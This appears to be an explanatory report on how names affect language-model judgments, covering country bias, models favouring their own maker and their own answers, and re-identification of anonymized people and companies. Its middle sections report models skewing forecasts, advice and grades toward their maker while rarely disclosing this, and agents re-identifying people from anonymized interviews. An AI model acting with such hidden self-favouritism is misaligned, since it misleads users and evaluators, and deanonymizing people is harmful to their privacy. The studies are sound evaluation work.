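A name can supply facts missing from the rest of the prompt, so a model that answers differently without the name is not necessarily answering better. Mazeika and colleagues added the words "who would otherwise die" partly for this reason. Without those words, a model might have assumed that patients in a country with good hospitals would survive anyway, and so preferred to save people elsewhere.

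A government's support for a policy can also be relevant. Countries that share reports of cyberattacks may reveal weaknesses in their own systems, so it matters which countries take part and whether they trust each other. In Chupilkin's experiment, Claude Sonnet's scores partly fit this reasoning. When asked only for a score, it rated the customs platform 1 point lower with Russian support than with American support, but the cyberattack platform about 29 points lower. Gemini rated the customs platform 48.5 points lower with Russian support, which is harder to justify on security grounds.

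Even Claude's larger penalty rests on the assumption that supporting a platform gives a country access to its data, which the prompt doesn't say. An evaluator could test whether this assumption explains the gap by stating in every version of the prompt that an independent body runs the platform and that the platform's supporters cannot see the reports.

The same act can have different legal consequences for different countries. Greece has joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and Turkey has not, so a lawyer might analyze a dispute between them differently depending on which country was accused. Abboud and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the legal assumptions the same in both versions. They acknowledge that country names may still affect how plausible a scenario seems. Telling the models to accept the hypothetical premise made both Qwen3.5 models and MiniMax-M2.7 more even-handed,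 so differences in plausibility seem to explain some of their uneven treatment.

Whether to hide party labels depends on what the answer is for. "A modern and objective immigration policy" could mean easier entry if the Greens wrote it and stricter controls if the FPÖ did, so a reader who wants to know what the party intends should see its name. A researcher who wants to measure how much the parties' manifestos differ should hide the names. Otherwise the model may classify the Greens' statements as more positive because of the party's name, and the researcher would mistake the name's effect for a difference in the texts.

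## Do models favour their own maker, and does hiding the name stop it?

A language model may have a stake in the company that built it, whereas it has no obvious stake in a dispute between Greece and Turkey. People ask models about investing in AI companies, and developers use models to grade other models' answers, so a preference for a model's own maker could distort the advice and the grades. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, lists a self-preference evaluation among its alignment tests.

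A model may react to a label such as "Anthropic" or "GPT-4o". It may also prefer text that resembles its own, even without a label. An evaluator can isolate the reaction to the label by changing the label while keeping the text the same, and can isolate the preference for the text by hiding the names.

### Forecasts that change with the company named

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked six models how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. The user first mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI. The question is about the whole industry, so the company's name should not change the answer. A low probability is good news for the investor, so a model that favors its maker would give a lower probability when the user mentions investing in its maker.

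In another question, the user quoted a post in which Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, tagged one of the companies. The model then estimated the chance that language models from any company will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. Here a higher probability favors the tagged company.

The researchers collected 1,000 answers for each company under each of three wordings. The table compares answers that mention the model's own maker with the average for the other five companies. Positive numbers are percentage points in the maker's favor.

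| Model | AI bubble, average | AI bubble, range over wordings | AGI, average | AGI, range over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.2 | +1.1 to +4.9 | +2.8 | +1.3 to +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.5 | +5.0 to +8.1 | +3.2 | +1.4 to +6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.3 | +0.1 to +3.7 | +0.8 | −0.3 to +2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 to +0.7 | −0.2 | −1.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.1 | −0.6 to +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.0 to +0.3 |
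| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.2 | −1.7 to −0.5 | −3.9 | −9.7 to +0.4 |

The Claude models leaned towards Anthropic, the GPT models were neutral, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so they warn against using the results to rank companies.

The same pattern appeared when a user with an interesting job asked for research relevant to a better-paid but duller offer. All the Claude models presented the research as more favorable to leaving when Anthropic made the offer than when the user already worked there. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Checking the citation would not reveal the bias, because the paper is real and much of the bias is in when the model cites it.

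### What the models disclosed

No single forecast can show that a model favored its maker, so Betley and colleagues estimated how many answers must have been biased to produce the difference between the two sets:

biased share = (p_own − p_other) / (1 − p_other)

Here p_own is the share of answers on the favorable side of a cut-off when the user names the model's maker, and p_other is the share when the user names another company. The cut-off is the median answer for the other companies, so p_other is about 50%. If p_own were 65%, an invented figure, the biased share would be 15/50, or 30%. The researchers matched these answers with the most candid reasoning available, so their method gives a minimum for how much the models concealed.

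On the bubble question, the Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said whether it had affected the estimate. No model acknowledged a skewed answer in more than 3.2% of its reasoning on either forecasting question. On the AGI question, the models usually mentioned no conflict. In the job task, Claude Fable 5 raised a possible conflict in 57.6% of its reasoning when the offer came from Anthropic and in 5.1% when Anthropic was the current employer. The other models did so less than 1% of the time.

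### Loyalty to the maker or an opinion of the company?

A critic who reanalyzed the published answers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave its lowest bubble estimate when the user named Anthropic, lower even than for Google. Compared with versions of the questions that named no company, most of Claude Opus 4.8's shift for Anthropic also appeared in Gemini's answers. Perhaps both models associate Anthropic with something that makes a crash seem less likely.

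To separate loyalty from a shared opinion, an evaluator needs both the version without a company and a disinterested model:

own-maker effect = (A − N for Claude) − (A − N for the disinterested model)

A is the answer when the user names Anthropic, and N is the answer when the user names no company. In an invented example, Claude's estimate falls from 40% for N to 35% for A, and the other model's falls from 50% to 46%. Subtracting the other model's change from Claude's gives an own-maker effect of −5 − (−4) = −1 point, although Claude's estimate fell by 5 points. As with the nameless resumes, comparing answers with N also distinguishes a bonus for one company from a penalty for another.

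A rival's model is an imperfect reference because it may be biased against its maker's competitors. Averaging over models from several companies would reduce this bias.

One of the paper's authors replied that models often interpret the bubble question as partly about the named company. Gemini's written reasoning shows this interpretation, which explains all of Gemini's bias but does not explain Claude's. However, that bias is against Google, so the reply does not explain Gemini's low estimate for Anthropic. Claude may also have considered facts about Anthropic without writing them down. In the hiring tests, models' written reasoning did not mention the influence of names.

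The author also pointed to the AGI and job tasks, which are less ambiguous and still show a lean towards Anthropic. This is a better answer, since the AGI question explicitly covers any company. But these tasks still need the same comparison with a disinterested model, because other models may also rate Anthropic highly.

The critic also objected that Claude Opus 4.8's gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold across the three wordings. If we treat these as a sample of possible wordings, the gap is not statistically significant (t = −2.29, when significance with three wordings requires a value beyond ±4.30). The author agreed that 20 wordings would have measured this variation better.

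Opus 4.7 does better on the same test. Its bubble gap between Anthropic and the other five companies has a t of about −7.3, so that result probably does not depend on these particular sentences. The t for its AGI gap is only about 2.3.

### Telling a model that it is a different model

Another solution is to keep the model and the labels the same and change only the identity that the model is given. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) did this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* after an accidental discovery. They had asked GPT-4o to place either its own name or a rival's next to words such as "love" and "terrible". On the public website, it favored its own name in at least 90% of its choices. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where no hidden instructions identified the model, it did so in close to 50%.

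Adding a single sentence that told the model its identity brought the preference back. GPT-4o favored "GPT" over "Gemini" in 94% of its choices when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. The same change cut its preference for OpenAI over Google from 98% to 10%. Models also favored "Kingo", an invented model, when the researchers gave them that identity. What the model had learned about the companies in training can't explain these reversals, because it was the same in each version.

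The effect was smaller in practical judgments. GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale.

| Identity given to GPT-4o | Chatbot runs on GPT | Chatbot runs on Gemini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 | +0.15 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 | −0.55 |

The name-swap calculation from the headphone example also works here. The effect of identity is half the difference between the two gaps, or 0.35 points. The average of the gaps is −0.20, so GPT-4o slightly favored the Gemini chatbot apart from any self-preference. An evaluator who tested only with the true identity would have found a gap of 0.15 and underestimated the effect by more than half.

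Lehr and colleagues found a similar pattern when models rated job candidates who praised one AI model or the other, and security software that ran on one or the other. In 20 of 24 comparisons across the three tasks, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity.

A model told "You are ChatGPT" may be playing a part. The researchers argue against this explanation because telling the model to be neutral hardly reduced the effect. That is weak evidence, since such instructions often fail to remove other effects of names. They tested mainly GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old.

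Software around a model can have a similar influence. *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 study of coding agents, tested Claude Opus 4.6 with and without Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The agent had to appoint an AI model as a judge in settings such as contract disputes, after reading that a rival to Claude was more reliable. It appointed Claude 92% of the time with the tool and 7% without it. When it had to choose a software library for a program, and the prompt described OpenAI's as better, it chose Anthropic's 88% of the time with the tool and 16% without it.

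Claude Code gives the model both an identity and a guide to using Anthropic's library, and the model cited this guide when explaining its choice of library. Results from the model without Claude Code may therefore not apply to the product that people use.

### News stories about the maker

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favorable each answer was. Because every company's models discussed the others' scandals, the experiment included many reference models. In simplified form, the measure is

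partiality = (own models on own stories − own models on other stories) − (other models on own stories − other models on other stories)

"Own" means the company under test. If one company's scandals are milder, every company's models should judge them more favorably, and the subtraction removes this difference. The full statistical model also adjusts for the story, the prompt and the scoring model. A value of 1 would mean that a company's models were as favorable as possible about their maker and as unfavorable as possible about every other company.

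Partiality was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, all highly significant. The researchers found no evidence of it for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The 95% intervals for those three end at 0.022 or lower, so any partiality there is probably smaller than the estimate for OpenAI.

OpenAI's models showed a small bias here but none in the forecasts, so a model that is neutral in one task may still be biased in another. At each of the four companies whose models showed bias, the newest model was the least biased. Finke and Casper suggest that newer models may be fairer or better at detecting when they are being tested. Their results do not show whether developers intended the bias, caused it by accident or had no part in it.

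### Identical work under different labels

Betley and colleagues also tested models as graders. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, picked the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. If the labels had no effect, each would win 25% of the time.

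Both agents favored the labels of the larger models, which suggests that they used reputation as a shortcut. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the Claude Opus 3 label 37% of the time and GPT-4o 26%, while Codex chose the two equally often. On everyday questions, each agent preferred its own company's larger model, even though it had separately rated the rival company's larger model slightly more capable at them. Beliefs about ability therefore do not fully explain the choices.

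A third agent, which ran Alibaba's Qwen and had no model of its own among the labels, also favored Anthropic's. Graders with no stake in the result may therefore share part of Claude Code's preference. Compared with Qwen, Codex gives the clearer evidence of favoritism, because its preference differed from Qwen's on both sets of questions. Betley and colleagues are more cautious about Codex, because GPT-5.4 showed no bias towards OpenAI in their other tests.

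The agents' messages to the user never mentioned that the labels had affected their assessments. Asking the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the label effect in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. When the text is the same under every label, keeping the label from the grader is enough to remove the label effect.

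Two other experiments found little or no favoritism. *Structured but Fragile* moved the names of four AI models among the computer-defense strategies they had chosen, then had the same models score the strategies on a six-point scale. ChatGPT scored strategies 0.33 points higher under its own name than with no name, and Claude 0.11 higher, while Gemini scored them 0.26 lower and Grok 0.19 lower. The average difference was zero. The models did respond to labels, since the "optimal defender" label described earlier raised a poor strategy's score by 1.68 points. With only 27 comparisons per model, the test could easily have missed a small preference.

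*The Quiet Bundling* gave coding agents 25 pieces of code to grade, each attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human or no one. Claude gave about the same grades to code attributed to itself and to Codex. Codex slightly favoured code attributed to itself over code attributed to Claude, and both agents gave their highest grades to code attributed to a human. Yet when the agents were free to choose a judge, they almost always chose their own company's model.

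The difference may lie in the task. The code came in five levels of quality, but the four answers in the file were probably much closer, so a label could decide the choice, as brand names do between similar products. The name can have even more influence when the task is to appoint a judge, because the prompt contains no work to assess.

### Preferring one's own answers when the names are hidden

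In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Every judge ranks the same text, so writing good answers does not by itself raise a model's number.

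All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 ranking positions on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting wins alone would have been misleading because it ignores how the other judges ranked each answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put it first overall, and its bias was 0.97. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, but still ranked it higher than the other judges did.

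The researchers then repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the names visible. The bias was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible, so hiding the names did not reduce the bias. If we treat the bias as the sum of two parts, the text contributes 1.24 positions and the name −0.09.

The small reduction may mean that the models corrected for a visible conflict of interest. Visible names could also lead all the judges to rely on the same reputations. Their rankings would then be more alike, which would lower a measure based on their disagreement.

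### Why anonymization leaves this preference in place

Removing a name affects a judgment only if the judge was using the name. But a model's habits of wording, idea of a complete answer and medical beliefs shape both its answers and its judgments. If it believes a certain drug is the best treatment, it will recommend that drug and then rank the recommendation highly, without recognizing the answer as its own.

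Familiar wording may have a similar effect. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges preferred text they found easier to predict. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own answers tend to be easy for it to predict. In Ansari and colleagues' data, judges also favored answers from their own company's models by 1.27 positions, which is consistent with a shared style or shared beliefs. But that average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it does not show that models favor other models from the same company.

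The preference does not depend only on style. In the anonymous part of *Structured but Fragile*, Gemini and Grok scored their own defense strategies slightly higher than those of the other models. Each strategy was only a list of security measures, so this small preference, if it is real, must come from the choice of measures.

An evaluator could have an outside model rewrite every answer in one style without changing its claims. If the bias shrank, style would be part of the cause. Any remaining bias would probably come from the content, which can't be removed without leaving nothing to judge. That bias might even be justified if the model were right and the other judges wrong. Checking this would require comparing the rankings with doctors' rankings, which Ansari and colleagues have not finished doing.

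Models do not always favour their own maker when authorship is hidden. The models that scored the news discussions for Finke and Casper did not know who had written them and showed no partiality towards their own company's models. They used a scoring guide for each prompt to rate how favourable each answer was rather than how good it was, which may have left less room for their own preferences. But a scoring guide alone is not enough to prevent bias, which in the medical study was 1.22 positions with scoring criteria and 1.26 without them.

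The preference arises when a model judges its own text, so an evaluator can avoid it by using a different judge. With all eight judges included, GPT-5.6 Sol had the fourth-best average rank, 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without each model's ranking of its own answer, the averages are about 4.67 and 4.47, which puts Sonnet ahead.

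## Can the model still tell who or what is being described?

Hiding the names did not stop models from favoring their own answers, because what they preferred was in the text itself. A text about a person, product or company can also reveal its subject after the name is removed. The model may recognize the particular entity from the remaining facts, which is called re-identification, or it may infer only a group, such as a gender or an ethnicity, from proxy cues. For example, a resume that lists Tamil and a cricket team suggests that the applicant is an Indian man but doesn't identify him. An evaluator has to check for each kind of leak separately, because a model that can't identify an applicant may still respond to the applicant's group.

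### Proxy cues in anonymized resumes

Tan and colleagues studied the details that employers usually leave in an anonymized resume. They had a model write 100 nameless resumes for real jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. With the originals, this gave 4,100 resumes. All resumes for the same job listed the same qualifications.

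The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash inferred each applicant's group as the resumes included more kinds of detail. Scores range from 0 to 1 and account for both missed and mistaken identifications.

| Details in the resume | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
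| All four, including hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone revealed ethnicity, while gender became clear only from several other details together. But the test never removed only the languages, so it doesn't show that deleting them would hide ethnicity. Volunteering at a mosque or performing a classical Indian dance would probably also reveal it. Human readers could infer both traits too. When 32 professionals in Singapore saw all four kinds of detail, they scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

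In the shortlisting test, 18 models scored every resume from 1 to 100. A group made the shortlist for a job if at least one of its five resumes got the top score. Since the qualifications were the same, every group should have made every shortlist. On average, a group made only about 30% of them, and the gap between the groups a model shortlisted most and least often averaged 6.3 percentage points. The gap is a better measure of group bias than the 30% figure, which mostly reflects irrelevant details breaking ties.

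Chinese men had the best average rank and Malay women the worst, and men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. Asking the models to explain their scores raised the average gap to 7.2 points, but the gap narrowed in eight models and widened in ten.

Tan and colleagues also had the models compare each version with the original resume, without the added details. For jobs that neither men nor women dominate, the Chinese versions won 64.8% of these comparisons and the Indian versions won 58.0%. Since both rates are above 50%, the models seem to have given Indian applicants a smaller bonus than Chinese applicants rather than a penalty.

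Some of the added details could be relevant to the job, since a robotics club may suggest technical ability. The researchers therefore ran another test with four models, changing only the line that listed languages. The Chinese version won most often with every model. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini.

None of the job advertisements required a particular language. But Mandarin could help an employee in a country where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, so the models may partly have been rewarding a skill. A language can be both a proxy cue and a relevant property, and this test cannot separate the two.

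### Asking which entity a masked text describes

An evaluator can test whether a model recognizes an entity by showing the model the masked text and asking who or what the text describes. The model can answer in its own words or choose from a list. *IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify unnamed people, places and events in personal memories, uses both formats.

Monaco and colleagues replaced all the names on the 24 product pages, then asked their four models to name the real brand behind each page. The models were right in 38% of answers. The rate ranged from zero on four pages to 100% on the two from the skincare brand The Ordinary. Gemini recognized the brand in 65% of its answers and DeepSeek in 14%.

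The researchers call the 38% an upper bound because the question prompts the model to guess, whereas the ranking task does not. In the rankings, no answer mentioned the original brand when the page carried another name. The bound applies only to naming the brand, though, because a model could infer that a page belongs to an expensive brand without knowing which one.

If recognition had restored the true brand's advantage, replacing the names with invented ones should have made less difference on the pages that models recognized most often. Monaco and colleagues found no such pattern, as the correlation between recognition and the brand effect was only 0.10. But with 24 pages, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

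Replacing only the product name with an invented one lowered the ranking by 0.24 positions on the 13 pages that models recognized more than a quarter of the time, and by 0.03 on the other 11. Leakage alone would make the drop smaller on the pages that models recognized more often. Perhaps the models know some products better, which makes those pages easier to recognize and gives their names more influence on the ranking. The same confounding could hide leakage in the brand effect, because the best-known brands may have both the largest true effects and the most leakage.

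Models can identify the subject more often when the text is company news. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed names, people, dates and price movements from news about large American companies. They then asked models to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same sector. Commercial models picked correctly in 62% to 74% of 400 cases, and the open-weight model Laya in 32%.

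Guessing from how much news each company usually receives would score 28%. The choice of wrong answers matters here, because the same guess would have scored 36% if the researchers had picked the other three companies at random. Assuming that a model either recognizes the company or guesses at the baseline rate, the share it recognizes is

recognized share = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

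This gives (0.74 − 0.28) / 0.72, or 64%, for the best model, 47% for the weakest commercial model, and about 6% for Laya.

Models can also identify companies without a list. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, masked the names in 327 transcripts of calls in which executives discuss their company's results. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the company's exact stock symbol for 66% of the transcripts.

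### Re-identifying people with and without web search

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether models could identify the real person behind each of 822 artificial interviews, which were based on public information. The five best model configurations, all with web search, identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. Without search, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28%, and GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. When only confident answers were counted, the average identification rate was 51% for professors and 6% for actors.

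Everyone in the test had identified themselves online and had a public web page, so these rates do not apply to people in general. Wen and Li found consistent matches for only 43 (3.4%) of 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names. They had no list of true identities to check these matches against.

In January 2026, Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* reported linking six of 24 interviews from the same collection to specific publications, a rate of 25%. All 24 came from scientists who had mentioned published work, which makes the interviews easier to trace. Much of the difference among the 3.4%, 25% and 48% rates therefore comes from who was sampled, so the rates don't show how fast models are improving.

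*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also tested models without web access. Given a person's ratings of two films, with some errors added, GPT-5 found the right record among 1,000 in 79% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 53%. A method designed for this task in 2008 found it in 56% to 60%. With web access, a Gemini agent named a person whose identity the researchers could confirm for 10 of 40 old search histories. The researchers had selected all 40 because they contained recurring personal details.

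An evaluator should give the model the same tools in the recognition check as in the evaluation, because a model that can search the web may work out a name it could not recall from memory.

### Recognizing an entity without being asked

A recognition check adds a question that isn't part of the real task, so the model's answer may not show what it does during that task. Ko and colleagues measured the difference by giving models two small tables, one anonymized, with exactly one person in both. In one version the user asked an ordinary question about the data, and in another they asked for anyone who appeared in both tables.

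| Model | Linked the person unasked | Linked the person when asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% |

The data were the same in both versions. A check that asked for the link would have greatly overstated what GPT-5 does unprompted, but only slightly overstated what Claude 4.5 does. Each percentage comes from 60 cases.

Even when a model recognizes an entity without being asked to, this may not affect its answer, as with Gemini 3.8 Flash and the celebrities' missing occupations in *When the Text Is Silent*. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) found that anonymized material still contained a lot of information about companies' identities, but the agents' answers were only weakly and inconsistently related to how well they remembered each company. Anonymizing the companies lowered a Qwen agent's score from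 36 to 31 out of 48, while a DeepSeek agent scored 29 either way.

Dehkordi and colleagues give three reasons to think that recognizing companies did not drive their models' ability to predict share prices. Restoring the company names did not improve the predictions of the model that recognized companies most often. Laya recognized few companies, yet its predictions showed the same pattern, matching price movements before the market opened but not after. The commercial models' predictions got worse in the final test period, whereas a model that remembered this period should have done well. The researchers acknowledge that none of these is a direct test of memory.

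In the earnings calls, the company's name and the date were nearly as useful to the model as the masked transcript. Efe and colleagues measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a company that later had to correct its accounts than to similar companies. The result was 0.665 with the masked transcript and 0.651 with only the name and date, where 0.5 is chance. The model was released after these corrections, so it may have memorized some of them.

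But similar scores do not prove that the model used the same information in both cases. Adding the transcript score to a prediction from public data raised accuracy by 0.069. When that prediction also included the name-only score, the transcript score still added 0.060, although the interval then included zero, so the name-only score explained little of the transcript score's contribution.

### Correcting a name effect for recognition

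If a model recognizes a masked entity and judges it as if the name were visible, masking changes nothing for that item. The measured name effect then comes only from the other items. With r as the share of masked items that the model recognizes,

measured effect = (1 − r) × true effect

true effect = measured effect / (1 − r)

Suppose a named version scores 10 points higher than the masked one and the model recognizes 40% of the masked items. The true effect is then 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 16.7 points.

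The confidence interval has to be divided by the same number. An interval from 4 to 16 points becomes one from 6.7 to 26.7, so the correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain, even if r is known exactly. When r is close to 1, the correction is of little use because a small error in r changes the result a lot.

The formula treats recognition as all or nothing, so it ignores cases where the model has only a vague idea of the entity. It also assumes that the name has the same effect on recognized and unrecognized items, but famous entities are easier to recognize and may also have larger name effects. The corrected figure is therefore an estimate for the unrecognized items only. If the effect were 16.7 points for those items but 30 for the recognized ones, the average over all items would be 0.6 × 16.7 + 0.4 × 30, or about 22 points.

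The most doubtful assumption is that the model always uses what it recognizes. If it does so for only a share u of the recognized items, the correction becomes

true effect = measured effect / (1 − r × u)

With r at 0.4, the estimate is 10 points if u is zero and 16.7 if u is 1. The study by Ko and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much u could vary. GPT-5 made the link unasked about 16% as often as when asked, and Claude 4.5 about 84% as often. Using these ratios for u gives estimates of 10.7 and 15.0 points. But the ratios come from a different task, and a link that a model makes may not affect its judgment.

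If the models judged every recognized product page by its original brand instead of the invented one, the brand effect of 0.44 positions would become 0.71 (0.44 / (1 − 0.38)). The models never mentioned the original brand in those rankings, which suggests that the true figure is closer to 0.44.

Uneven recognition can also create a false difference between groups. The model in the study by Efe and colleagues recognized 71% of the companies with no later correction and 57% of those with one. If a visible name raised every company's score by 10 points, and the model scored each company it recognized as if the name were visible, masking would lower the average score by 2.9 points in the first group and 4.3 in the second. An evaluator who compares groups should therefore measure r in each of them.

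### Reducing leakage or avoiding it

The simplest remedy is to report the name effect separately for items the model can identify and items it can't. This requires no assumption about u, because recognition should not affect the unrecognized items. The evaluator should ask the recognition question in a separate conversation, so it doesn't prompt the model to think about identity during the judgment. However, the unrecognized items are probably more obscure, so the result may not apply to famous entities. With 24 product pages, each group is also too small for a precise estimate.

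Removing more cues lowers recognition but rarely eliminates it. Wen and Li tried several methods on 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. The table gives the average over 12 model configurations.

| Change to the interview | People identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original anonymization | 75.1% |
| Software masks the remaining names | 62.0% |
| Software masks names and a model paraphrases the text | 45.9% |
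| A trained model finds identifying passages, which are then cut | 35.1% |
| False details replace identifying ones | 34.2% |

The starting rate is high because the researchers left out people whom no model had identified. After the software masked names, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Inserting false details was the most effective way to prevent identification on average, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details also change the facts, which would spoil a test meant to change only the name.

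Telling the models not to identify anyone lowered the rate to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, the right name had already appeared in its search results. So an evaluator can't assume that a model failed to identify someone just because it didn't give a name.

An evaluator can also repeat the masking until a model no longer identifies the subject, as *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) does with financial texts. The checking model should be at least as good at recognizing subjects as the model under evaluation, because a commercial model may easily identify a subject that Laya can't.

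Evaluators can avoid re-identification by inventing both the name and the facts, so there is no real entity to identify. A recognition check is still useful because models sometimes claim to recognize invented names. Invented people also still have languages and hobbies, which can act as proxy cues. Tests on invented companies cannot show how a model treats a real one such as Duracell.

A model can't have learned the outcomes of events that happened after its training, but it may easily recognize the companies involved. Dehkordi and colleagues have planned a test on news published from October 22, 2026, after the release of all the models they studied. If the predictions hold up, the models can't have relied on memory of the outcomes, although they may still be drawing on the companies' reputations.

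To prevent recognition as well, evaluators need to use a new entity, such as one of the recently founded brands that Monaco and colleagues propose. They also need to turn off web access, or the model could look the entity up. New material is useful as a test only for a short time, since the next generation of models may have trained on it.

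## Does removing names also remove information the judgment needs?

Removing more details makes an entity harder to recognize, but the judgment may depend on some of those details. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues give the example of a firm with an annual income of $10 million. That would be a terrible result for Apple and a very good one for a firm that had never made a profit. A model given only the label "FIRM_1" can't distinguish these cases.

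A simple comparison of named and nameless versions counts this loss as bias. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024), for example, has a model rate a sentence about a company's results from 1 to 5 and defines the bias as

bias = score with the company's name − score without it

This includes any cases in which the name helped the model understand the sentence. With financial text, researchers can use later share prices to check whether the judgment was more accurate with or without the name.

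### Look-ahead bias and the distraction effect

Researchers usually test a trading strategy on past news by calculating what it would have earned. This is risky with a language model, because its training data may include what happened next. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, describe two ways a model's prior knowledge can distort the test. Look-ahead bias occurs when the model remembers what happened right after the news, and the distraction effect occurs when its general knowledge of the company distorts its reading of the text.

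Their example is a headline saying that Google will announce its third-quarter 2019 results tomorrow. The headline is neither good nor bad news, but a model may call it bad news because it remembers that the results were poor, which is look-ahead bias. If the model remembers only that Google had a good year, it may call the headline good news, which is a distraction effect.

Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They then replaced the names of the company and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah" and repeated the test. In each case, they simulated a portfolio that bought shares after headlines it judged good and bet against them after headlines it judged bad, holding each position for one day and ignoring trading costs. The table shows the portfolio's average daily return in hundredths of a percentage point.

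| Headlines | With names | Without names | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, within the training period | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, within the training period | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web, after the training period | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the training period | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Within the training period, trading on headlines without names earned more. Since recalling the next day's price can only help, Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction reduced returns more than look-ahead bias raised them. For instance, when Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan, GPT-3.5 classified the headline as bad news for Allergan with the company names included and as good news without them. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have drawn on training data about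 the collapse, which didn't help predict the next day's price.

Removing names did not always make the judgments more accurate, even when it raised returns. On the web headlines from the training period, GPT-3.5 got the direction wrong 39% of the time without names and 18% with them, but its errors with names cost more. The Thomson Reuters headlines, all about large companies, are clearer evidence that removing names helped, because the model was also wrong less often without them.

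### Masking until a model cannot identify the company

Engelberg, Manela and colleagues (2025) proposed a more thorough method called entity neutering. One model masks everything related to the company and paraphrases the text, then another tries to identify the company. The process repeats until the second model fails. They tested this on more than 500,000 financial news articles, according to an abstract published by the Universidad de Chile. When the company stayed hidden, a model found the same tone in the original and rewritten articles more than 90% of the time, and both versions predicted returns about equally well.

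Wu and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion. They used GPT-4o-mini on earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, after the model's training data ended. The model could not have remembered the outcomes, so look-ahead bias could not explain any advantage of the original text. They masked each transcript in two ways, once with software that finds names and numbers and once with up to three rounds of Engelberg and colleagues' method.

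GPT-4o-mini then scored the tone of each call and the chance that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. The last two columns of the table show the increase in the share return on the day of the call, and in the probability of a downgrade, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the matching score.

| Transcript | Companies the model could still name | Share return | Downgrade |
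|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 2.49 points | 6.1 points |
| Masked by software | 66.9% | 2.33 points | 4.7 points |
| Repeatedly masked and paraphrased | 9.0% | 2.33 points | 4.9 points |

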